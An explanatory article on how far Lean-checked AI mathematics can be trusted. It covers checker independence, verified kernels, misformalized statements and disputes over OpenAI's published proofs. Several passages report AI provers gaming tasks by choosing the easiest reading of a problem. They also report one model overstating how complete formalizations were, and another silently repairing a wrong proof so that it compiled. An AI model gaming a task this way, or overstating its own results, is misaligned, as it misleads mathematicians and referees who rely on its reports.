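Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, in January 2026. It had five checkers in February, seven in March and 36 by early December, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX. By then it was testing them on 97 bad proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may also decline a test, for example if it doesn't support a Lean feature.

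The five checkers that come with Lean got these results:

| Checker | Language | Origin | Bad proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | 0 | 150 |
| nanoda | Rust | Chris Bailey, working independently | 0 | 148 |
| lean4lean | Lean | Carneiro, following the official kernel | 0 | 143 |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, under Breitner's supervision | 0 | 144 |
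| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | 0 | 144 |

Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. When the other checkers did not accept a valid proof, they declined it rather than rejecting it. Both outcomes inconvenience honest authors, but neither lets a false theorem through.

When someone finds a new way to fool a checker, Breitner and his colleagues can add it to the tests, and the checkers' developers then repair their programs. The column of zeros therefore shows that these checkers resist known tricks, but it is little evidence that they would resist a new one.

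Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one bad proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. If each checker's mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 bad proofs, the chance of six agreeing on any one of them would be less than 1 in 100,000. The six include two pairs of closely related programs, which explains some of the agreement, but that still leaves four projects, in several programming languages, with the same mistake. The proof all six accepted involves nested inductive types, which were also behind the Collatz fault.

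People who write checkers also have little guidance besides the official kernel. Breitner noted in February that nobody had settled whether a checker should copy all of its odd behavior or only the sensible parts. Two people who have never seen each other's code can still misunderstand Lean in the same way.

The checkers are also less independent than their number suggests. Several entries are variants of others. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental checker in an earlier round began as a copy of nanoda. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls lean4lean "not really an independent implementation" because it follows the official kernel so closely.

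### How much a second checker adds

Suppose checker A accepts a randomly chosen bad proof with probability a, and checker B does so with probability b. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it with probability ab. For example, if a is 1/100 and b is 1/50, then ab is 1/5,000. Out of 5,000 bad proofs, A accepts about 50, and B accepts about one of those.

Now suppose that B's author copied some of A's code, including a fault that makes both checkers accept 40 of the 5,000 bad proofs. A still accepts 50 bad proofs and B still accepts 100, so each looks as reliable as before when tested alone. But at least 40 bad proofs now get past both, so the probability that both accept a bad proof rises from 1/5,000 to about 1/125. In general, that probability is a multiplied by the chance that B accepts a bad proof that A has accepted. This chance is b, or 1/50, if the checkers' mistakes are independent,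 but the shared fault raises it to about 40/50. A third checker with the same fault would also accept all 40.

The formula fails when an author searches for faults, even if the checkers share nothing. The checkers are public, so the author can test attempts in private and submit only one that works. If each attempt has a 1/5,000 chance of fooling both checkers, 23,000 attempts give a 99% chance of success. Looking for one fault at a time is faster. In the same example, finding a fault in A takes 100 attempts on average, and finding one in B takes 50. If the author can combine the two faults in one proof, fooling both checkers takes about 150 attempts on average instead of 5,000. Adding B therefore makes an accidental error 50 times less likely to go undetected, but may add only about 50 attempts to a determined author's work.

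The faults of summer 2026 include an example of each case. After the Collatz file appeared, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the official kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), nanoda, an independent program, caught all of them. Lean4lean, however, had the same fault as the official kernel, because Carneiro had carried over that part of the code. Kumar's file combined a separate fault in each checker.

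Nanoda has caught several errors that a kernel missed, which partly answers Paulson's objection to independent checkers. But researchers were looking for such errors, and no one has described a false theorem that mathematicians believed until a second checker rejected it.

A second checker can also help without catching a false theorem. If two kernels disagree about the same file, at least one of them has a fault or a limitation that its author can investigate. Lean (2026) said in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". Breitner reported in February that just writing the Arena's early tests had exposed problems in both nanoda and lean4lean. De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that people who rely on a second checker must keep both programs up to date.

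### Proving a checker correct

Carneiro lists three defenses against faults in a checker: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. He expects testing to miss most soundness bugs, because they usually occur in situations the developer never considered. Independently written checkers can still share faults, and a determined author may still get a false proof past them. Formal verification means proving that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. An author could then search indefinitely without finding a fault in the checker's algorithm.

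People have been trying to verify proof checkers for about twenty years. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel. Because of Gödel's theorem, he needed an additional axiom for the full logic. In Milawa, Jared Davis started with a simple checker and used it to verify a series of more powerful ones. The MetaCoq project has done similar work for the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq. Carneiro considers MetaCoq the project most similar to his own effort to verify lean4lean.

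Lean4lean was unfinished when the kernel faults of July 2026 became known, so Breitner looked for a quicker alternative. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in set theory. He called this a "verifying" checker rather than a verified one because it would prove that its reasoning was correct on each proof it accepted, without proving anything about the program as a whole.

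The method gives every Lean expression e a meaning as a set, written [e]. If the checker simplifies e to e′, it must also prove that [e] = [e′]. For example, when it replaces 2 + 2 by 4, it must prove that both mean the same set. If it decides that e has type t, it must prove that [e] is a member of [t]. A mistake in the checker's ordinary code would then do no harm, because the checker could not justify the step.

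Within a few weeks the program could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, partly because it had to keep track of all the statements about sets. It also had to work out some types more than once. For example, to simplify "add 1" applied to 3 into 3 + 1, the checker had to justify that "add 1" is a function and that 3 is an input it allows. Neither follows from the whole expression being a member of the set of natural numbers, so the checker had to work out the types of both parts again. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

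He abandoned the program but turned part of it into a separate tool, which he announced on August 17. That part justified the rules for nested inductive types by building the types from simpler ones and producing ordinary Lean proofs that the rules hold. The tool can build any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, so it might help anyone who wants to verify a checker.

Con-leche, the verified checker that followed, needs no justification for each step because a theorem about the whole program was proved in advance. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced it on October 15. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche uses fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

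The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the definitions, axioms and theorems that the checker has accepted, and a model interprets each of them as a set in a way that respects Lean's rules. As in Werner's translation of type theory into set theory, a false proposition becomes the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of one. As the Lean and Mathlib communities point out, this also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed, because the theorem connects what the program accepts directly to set theory.

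This guarantee is somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checks con-leche's proof. A fault in that kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof about con-leche. Other checkers can also examine the proof, which makes this unlikely. The Arena includes a large test file named after con-leche, apparently containing its exported code and proofs, and nanoda accepts it.

Verified checkers can also be more limited than ordinary ones. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it used a type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

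### The longer route

Carneiro's project is more ambitious because he wants to verify lean4lean, a checker that works in nearly the same way as the official kernel. Because of this similarity, lean4lean is a poor independent check on the kernel, but a proof that lean4lean is correct would be good evidence that the kernel's methods are correct too. The proof would not cover the kernel's C++ code.

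Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history, and Lean 3 had several external checkers. Lean 4 changed so much that those checkers no longer worked with it, and Carneiro wrote lean4lean partly to replace them. In January 2026, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had yet formalized the proof that Lean's logic is sound. In August, the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, where the Collatz fault was.

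De Moura says that Carneiro would have found the Collatz fault when he tried to complete that part of the verification. This is plausible, because a proof about a checker can't be completed if the checker lacks a check that the proof needs. The project had already exposed the mistake in Carneiro's earlier work on Lean's typing rules, and the attempt to verify the checker also revealed a soundness bug. In October de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. In December Breitner mentioned rumors that an AI system had finished the theory, though nobody had published the result.

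### What people still have to trust

Trusting a verified checker means relying on the theorem proved about it, so someone has to read that theorem and decide whether it guarantees enough. For example, con-leche's theorem would also hold for a useless checker that rejected every proof. The theorem also does not guarantee that an accepted proof establishes the intended claim. If an author defines `Even` so that it holds for every integer, the resulting environment still has a model. Users therefore still need to compare the proof with a trusted challenge file, and con-leche has its own option for this.

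Errors can also come from the compiler or the runtime, the supporting code that a compiled program needs while it runs. The theorem describes con-leche as a function in Lean's logic, but a computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produced from that function. The text-handling fault that Trail of Bits found with help from GPT-5.6 shows that the function and the machine code can behave differently.

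In April 2026 kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reported another fault, a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the author had found by testing a verified program for handling ZIP files. A specially made 156-byte file could make the runtime reserve 23 bytes of memory and then try to read an enormous amount of data into them. The proof about the program could not rule this out, because it did not cover the runtime that the program runs on.

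To reduce this risk, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs would share any flaw in the theorem about con-leche, but they use different compilers and runtimes, and de Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to affect both. Lean's most thorough check also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

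Both programs still depend on the processor and the operating system. Running them on different kinds of machine takes little effort and makes a shared hardware fault less likely. They also depend on the set theory behind con-leche's proof. All 36 checkers implement essentially the same logic, so a contradiction in it could let every checker that lacks its own correctness proof accept a false theorem. Con-leche's theorem shows that this can't happen for any proof con-leche accepts, as long as the set theory is consistent. That assumption is much older and better tested than the correctness of any of these programs.

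The guarantee also applies only to a particular version of the checker. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying Lean's kernel, and Breitner has to make the same changes to con-leche and repair its proof each time. Lean's developers also want to verify parts of the compiler. That seems a sensible priority, since people found faults in Lean's compiled code and runtime in 2026.

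## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Even a flawless checker can certify the wrong theorem. The misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that the Xena Project uses as a warning amounts to this:

```lean
theorem fermat_misstated (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

The statement is false because `ℕ` includes 0. Adding the assumptions `(ha : 0 < a)` and `(hb : 0 < b)` repairs it.

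Suppose the author makes the repair but types the first inequality backwards. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem no longer covers any case, and Lean accepts a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem fermat_vacuous (a b c n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (ha : a < 0) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The author gets a successful build and no hint that anything is wrong.

Forgetting to exclude 0 makes the formal statement false and so impossible to prove, which does little harm while people are trying to prove the theorem. But if an AI system has to prove or refute an open conjecture whose formal statement has a similar gap, it can refute the statement by setting three variables to 0, without settling the conjecture.

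### Kinds of misformalization

Zero causes errors in other edge cases too. In a problem from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, N was supposed to be the smallest period of a sequence, so the formal version assumed that no number below N was a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0 steps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this made the assumptions contradictory, so a solver could prove the conclusion without doing any combinatorics.

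Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, even where mathematicians would leave it undefined. Lean accepts both of these lines:

```lean
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

In Lean, dividing by zero returns 0, and so does subtracting a natural number from a smaller one. The expression 1/(x − 1) is therefore 0 when x is 1, though in ordinary mathematics it is never 0. The equation n − 5 = 0 has six solutions in Lean's natural numbers, 0 through 5, instead of the usual one. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, but an author who forgets them can write a statement that looks right without meaning what they intended.

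Quantifiers in the wrong order can be hard to spot. A sequence is bounded above if there is one number C that no term exceeds. If the author lets C depend on the term, every sequence passes:

```lean
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) : ∀ n, ∃ C : ℝ, f n ≤ C :=
  fun n => ⟨f n, le_refl _⟩
```

If the formal statement that a sequence is bounded lets the bound depend on the term, a proof can choose each term as its own bound. Many research theorems state that a single constant works for all cases, so this mistake can make a hard theorem trivial.

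A missing hypothesis usually makes a theorem too strong, and often false. One problem in ProverBench, another test collection, is to find the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in terms of u = y − 2x. The Lean version omits this definition of u, so u could be any integer. It also requires the formula to hold for every exponent n, when each solution should have its own n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the original problem had also swapped x and u in its answer, so even a perfect translation would have been false.

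Deciding whether a mismatch matters takes mathematical judgment, and auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from linear algebra in which the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this condition, but the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees the required subspace in any dimension. The formal theorem is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

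Definitions are the hardest to check, because a theorem can look right while one of its words means something other than what was intended. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) found in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that papers often leave experts to infer which meaning the author intends. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may be an ordinary function that satisfies it at every point, or a "weak" solution that satisfies it only in an averaged sense. Proving that weak solutions exist is generally easier, so a formal proof that used the wrong definition might establish a much easier result.

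### How much there is to read

Many famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, need only definitions that Mathlib already has. To find out how common this is, Browning and colleagues examined all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published from 2020 to mid-2026. They rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean, without proving it:

| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean |
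|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has every definition) | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 |
| 5 (the definitions are a major research project) | 30 | 0 |

The 50 statements took ten months. Browning and colleagues think that in several large fields, such as symplectic geometry, it is often essentially impossible to state theorems until Mathlib grows.

AI systems can write the missing definitions much faster, but somebody then has to read them. For example, someone has proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in algebraic geometry, for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. According to the Xena Project, the statement alone, without any proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of Lean beyond Mathlib, which lacks basic ingredients such as the cycle class map.

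The file that formally states Axiom's classification of finite simple groups imports even more code, over 250,000 lines in more than 900 files from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

### Lean code for a different theorem

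A formal statement can be free of mistakes and still not be the theorem readers think it is. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the proposition in the Lean code, the theorem in the paper and the achievement in the announcement. A checker examines only the proposition in the code.

The formal statement is furthest from what was meant in about 38 of the 290 Lean files (13%) in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which do not state their paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this "already an impressive achievement", but it is not the conjecture, so readers have to judge the rest of the argument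 in prose. He suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished.

The Erdős problems offer a milder case. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs are exactly one unit apart, for some constant C. OpenAI's counterexample of May 2026 has at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a formal disproof showing that for every C, some arbitrarily large sets of points exceed Erdős's bound. This is a weaker result, since C/log log n shrinks toward 0 as n grows while δ stays fixed. The package follows a one-page argument by Levent Alpöge, who deliberately gave up the stronger result to keep the proof elementary. Its notes explain this and point out that the Lean community's own benchmark requires the stronger version. The formal proof refutes Erdős's conjecture, but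 a reader who saw only that Lean had confirmed "the disproof" might think it had confirmed OpenAI's full result.

Clear disclosure prevents most of this confusion. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The six papers also prove, among much else, that there are infinitely many such spaces. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the Lean theorem is only that the conjecture is false, and OpenAI's release note lists the infinite family among the results the theorem leaves out.

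*Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) goes further in an appendix, where a table matches the paper's results with the Lean theorems that prove them and marks whether Lean proves each result "as stated" or in another form. A referee could check a table like this in an afternoon. The appendix also identifies an unformalized part of one lemma and explains why the formal proof doesn't need it.

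### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

OpenAI published ten results on August 1, 2026, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. Every countable group Γ has an associated algebra of operators, L(Γ), and very different groups often produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that L(Γ) determines Γ completely when Γ is an ICC group with property (T). A counterexample is a pair of such groups that differ but have the same algebra.

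J. L. Nielsen responded that month with a paper whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, called the disproof "invalid", and reported two independent reasons for its failure, both formalized in Lean without placeholders. The abstract ends, "The conjecture remains open."

Both sides had Lean code. Unless Lean has a soundness bug, it can't accept proofs of both a theorem and its negation. So if both sides' code compiles, Nielsen's theorems can't contradict OpenAI's formal theorem. The two sides must then disagree about what some of the code means, which running more checkers would not resolve.

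*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) settles the main question with a different counterexample, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and drafted before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. The combined group's algebra depends on D only through a related space of points, and it preserves how H moves those points but not how to add them. OpenAI uses the same H with two different choices of D. In one, adding any element to itself gives 0, while in the other, some elements give 0 only when four copies are added together. The two combined groups have the same algebra even though the groups are different. Zhou keeps D and H the same and changes how H acts on D.

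*Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives yet another pair of such groups. The conjecture is false, and Nielsen was wrong to call it open.

The evidence also suggests that OpenAI's own proof is valid. Zhou studied OpenAI's construction closely enough to compare it with Zhou's own, and would have gained credit for finding that it failed, but describes it as an infinite family of groups with the required properties. In Sienicki and Sienicki's audit, the one detailed review of that chapter judged the main construction sound. Sienicki and Sienicki add that Zhou confirms only that the conjecture is false, because Zhou has one pair of groups and OpenAI claims infinitely many. The stronger claim still depends on OpenAI's proof, which Lean has checked.

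### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Lean code came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that the code does not follow the paper.

Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function F. Both functions repeat in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The paper and the code give these bounds, where the constant may depend on m:

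- Paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ constant × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, numbered by pairs of integers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Solving for φ raises this exponent by one, and taking m derivatives raises it by m, which leaves |k|⁻³. A sum over pairs of integers converges whenever the exponent is below −2, so the paper's m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, which requires an extra derivative. Since F is smooth, it has derivatives of every order, and the rest of the formal proof works with the weaker bound.

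Their other example is an estimate of how much pressure contributes near the edge of a large region. The Lean code proves a different bound, which includes an additional quantity, by another method. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. They accept the theorem itself, writing that "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They object to treating the code as a check on the paper's lemmas. In a school-level example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw it compile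 could easily have concluded that the original proof was right.

They are right about this, and OpenAI is right about its theorem. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its paper, which is fair for the main result but could mislead someone who wants to reuse a lemma. The four-dimensional Poincaré release is similar. According to GeekRadar, its lead paper distinguishes the spaces using Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof uses a count of monopoles. The theorem therefore has two separate arguments, and Lean has checked only the second.

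Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halping problem, which no program can solve. So no translator can be guaranteed to be faithful to every possible text. People can still check a particular statement, just as mathematicians still prove theorems even though provability is undecidable.

### How often are statements wrong?

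The reported error rates for formal statements vary with who wrote the statements and how thoroughly they were checked. The best evidence on how often careful experts make mistakes comes from Browning and colleagues, who wrote their 50 statements by hand and had experienced Lean users review each one in depth. They then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%) that the human reviewers had missed. The team corrected them before release, and nobody had found another by October.

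Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 statements at that time, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, about one for every seven statements. Some statements may have needed several fixes.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to search for errors in about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. The programs raised 4,833 warnings, many of which may be false alarms or repeats of the same problem in different versions. A program could prove that 398 of the findings were real errors, about 4 per 100 problems, for example by producing a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses are contradictory. This count leaves out mistakes that only a reader would notice, such as a statement that is true but too weak. The benchmarks also consist mostly of school and undergraduate problems, which are easier to state than research problems.

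All these figures count mistakes of any kind, including many that would only have made a theorem unprovable. None of the studies measured how often an accepted proof establishes something easier than its readers believe, which is more important.

### Catching a wrong statement

In February 2026, as mathematicians waited for the first set of First Proof solutions, Terence Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. Tao listed two dangers:

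1. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three, or rely on malicious programs that change how Lean behaves.
2. The formal statement may contain subtle errors that allow a proof "on a technicality", particularly if an AI system wrote the statement too.

Comparator, an axiom audit and independent checkers deal with the first danger. The second calls for different remedies.

The obvious check is to have an expert read the formal statement. This works well for a famous conjecture that takes a few lines to state, because many people know what it should mean. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Timothy Chow thought an ordinary lemma in a preprint would be much harder to check. He thought an average referee would struggle to make sure that the Lean theorem matches the written one, even if the author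 is honest and helpful. The 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements suggest that above-average referees struggle too.

AI audits helped in that project, partly because the models were prompted to try special cases of the definitions and to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof of the theorem, which would expose a misformalization. A person still needs to confirm automated judgments. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that matches each item in a paper with the Lean code. In tests on 98 items, one AI model reported some partly formalized results as more complete than they were, while another labeled some faithfully formalized results as partial. *Fyan* (2026) describes a deliberately strict audit, on the reasoning that a missed error spreads to everything built on it, whereas a false alarm only requires another round of repairs. The audit raised 39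 false alarms on 835 statements. Most such tests use isolated statements, but *LeanReviewBench* (2026) takes its examples from whole projects, where the meaning of a theorem may depend on definitions in many files.

Test lemmas are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. For instance, a library might define M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, and prove that it is a simple group with exactly 7,920 elements. Only one group fits that description, so a reader could trust the definition without studying it. Counting the elements of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, is much harder, but it should be possible to prove other known facts about it. In Rute's thread, Joseph Myers pointed out that it takes fewer lemmas to show that a definition means what its author intended than to make it convenient for serious work. Readers could reasonably expect anyone who publishes thousands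 of lines of new definitions to supply at least the lemmas that show the definitions mean what was intended.

Translating the formal statement back into prose lets people who can't read Lean compare it with the original. But an AI translator may correct mistakes without saying so. Given the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, it might write "positive integers" because the theorem is well known. It should work without access to the paper and spell out every definition. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back also needs checking for faithfulness. They are right, but the method still catches some errors, because a mistake in the formal statement stays hidden only if the translation back conceals it.

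The most useful precaution is probably to have someone other than the prover write the statement, since that person gains nothing from making it easier to prove. Rute called for trusted people to prepare challenge files for well-known open problems, using only Mathlib where possible, so that everyone has the same target before anyone claims a proof. These files can also contain mistakes, but many people can check the same file over a long time, and each correction helps every later attempt. This works less well for new theorems, because if an AI system invents both a result and the definitions needed to express it, nobody could have written the statement in advance.

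### When a hard proof supports its own definitions

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If the definition of the Monster mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. Since the real Monster is a finite simple group, the formal statement would then be false and could have no valid proof. The same argument applies to each of the 26 sporadic groups.

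The proof therefore shows that the list is complete, but not that everything on it belongs there. If a definition were so loose that it fitted many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove and Lean would still accept the proof. A reader with limited time should mainly check for definitions that are too broad.

A long proof that uses the expected ideas is evidence that the formal statement is right, because a random mistake in a definition tends to make a deep theorem either false or trivial, and such a proof makes both unlikely. The evidence is weaker if the proof is merely long, since AI systems can write thousands of lines about an easy theorem. It is also weak if a slightly easier version of the problem would still be hard. The Lean proof of Corollary 5.4 in the paper on Lech's conjecture presumably took real mathematics, and it would have looked much the same to someone who believed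 it was the full result. A prover trained to get proofs accepted also does not make mistakes at random, because training will tend to lead it to an easy reading of the problem if there is one.

That last point can also count in a statement's favor. By October 2, AI provers had produced accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements. Anyone competing on the leaderboard would have benefited from a faulty definition that made a proof easier, yet nobody had reported one.

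### Wrong statements in prose

Prose statements contain mistakes too, even in the best journals. The AI audits found that in seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. Nearly all the omissions were trivial. Tao and three other mathematicians forgot to exclude the empty set in their paper on Marton's conjecture, and a theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials fails as stated when the degree n is 2. These omissions probably misled no one, because human readers supply such assumptions without noticing.

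An AI system may not interpret a question as it was meant. Aletheia, for example, tends to choose the easiest reading. A prose proof can therefore answer the wrong question, just as a formal one can, and the mistake may be harder to find in prose because nothing forces the author to fix the meaning of each term.

Critics can also misread a prose proof. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an early audit of one of OpenAI's August papers that found an apparent error in a probability formula. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar above one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

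## How often are informal AI proofs wrong, and do graders notice?

The error rate of informal AI proofs depends on the model, the problems, and how many bad attempts someone discarded before publishing the rest. The best evidence about recent models comes from OpenAI's October 2026 release and a 2026 series of tests in which experts refereed AI answers to unpublished research problems.

### The October release

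On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math papers by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 families and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The repository included a warning that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website.

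OpenAI counted Lean proofs for about 42% of its main results, but other counts differ. Buzzard wrote on the Xena Project blog that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, though his figure of 290 results would be 40% of 722. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Leaving out the roughly 38 files that do not state their paper's main theorem gives 35%. The share may also have changed, because OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

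OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, less than 24 hours after releasing them because of a single wrong sign. The sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

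A wrong sign can do this much damage because proofs often need two quantities to cancel. If the author wrote x − x where the correct calculation gives x + x, the total is 2x, not 0, and an object that depended on the cancellation may not exist. A later paper that builds on this object is then flawed even if all its own steps are valid, and a careful referee who read only that paper could find nothing wrong.

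OpenAI also revised 14 papers. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. So some of the 14 had a faulty proof and others had only an unclear or badly stated one. A company spokesperson said the corrections were part of an iterative process, as with any research manuscript, and that OpenAI would withdraw whatever it could not fix.

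The three withdrawn papers are 0.4% of the release, or 0.7% of the roughly 430 papers without Lean code. In mid-November Buzzard still counted only three. These percentages are minimums, because they count only the errors found so far. If readers had found one fatal error in ten, about 30 of the papers would be wrong, and nobody knows what share they have found. The percentages also reflect OpenAI's choice of what to release as much as the model's accuracy. The 372 families correspond to about 9% of the problems OpenAI tried. For many of the others, the model may have written bad proofs that nobody outside the company has seen.

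The formalized papers are probably more reliable, but the withdrawals are poor evidence for this. All three withdrawn papers failed because of the same sign error, so they count as one independent error. About 60% of the papers had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would have started in one of them about 60% of the time. Even three unrelated errors would all have occurred in papers without Lean code about one time in five.

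The two groups of papers also differ in other ways. OpenAI may have formalized the results that were easiest to state in Lean, or dropped a formalization when it found a gap in the proof. Critics looking for mistakes also had more reason to read the unformalized papers. A better argument for trusting the formalized papers is that Lean's kernel rejects sign errors, such as writing x − x where the calculation gives x + x.

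### From the Olympiad to research problems

In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade several leading models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The models averaged less than 5% of the points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, earned about 25%. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's prover had scored nearly perfectly on a past Putnam competition, so error rates from early 2025 are mainly of historical interest.

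Contest problems have known solutions and can be solved with a fairly small set of techniques. To test models on research problems, a group of mathematicians began a project called First Proof. In the first round, they posted ten questions from their own work in February, kept the answers encrypted, and gave entrants a week (*First Proof*, 2026). The models solved more than half of the problems "with varying levels of autonomy", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

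That result is hard to interpret, because the organizers set no rules about human help and did not grade the answers. OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts to present, and it called the work "a fast sprint". An error rate measured after an expert has picked the most convincing attempt is a poor guide to the model's error rate without that selection.

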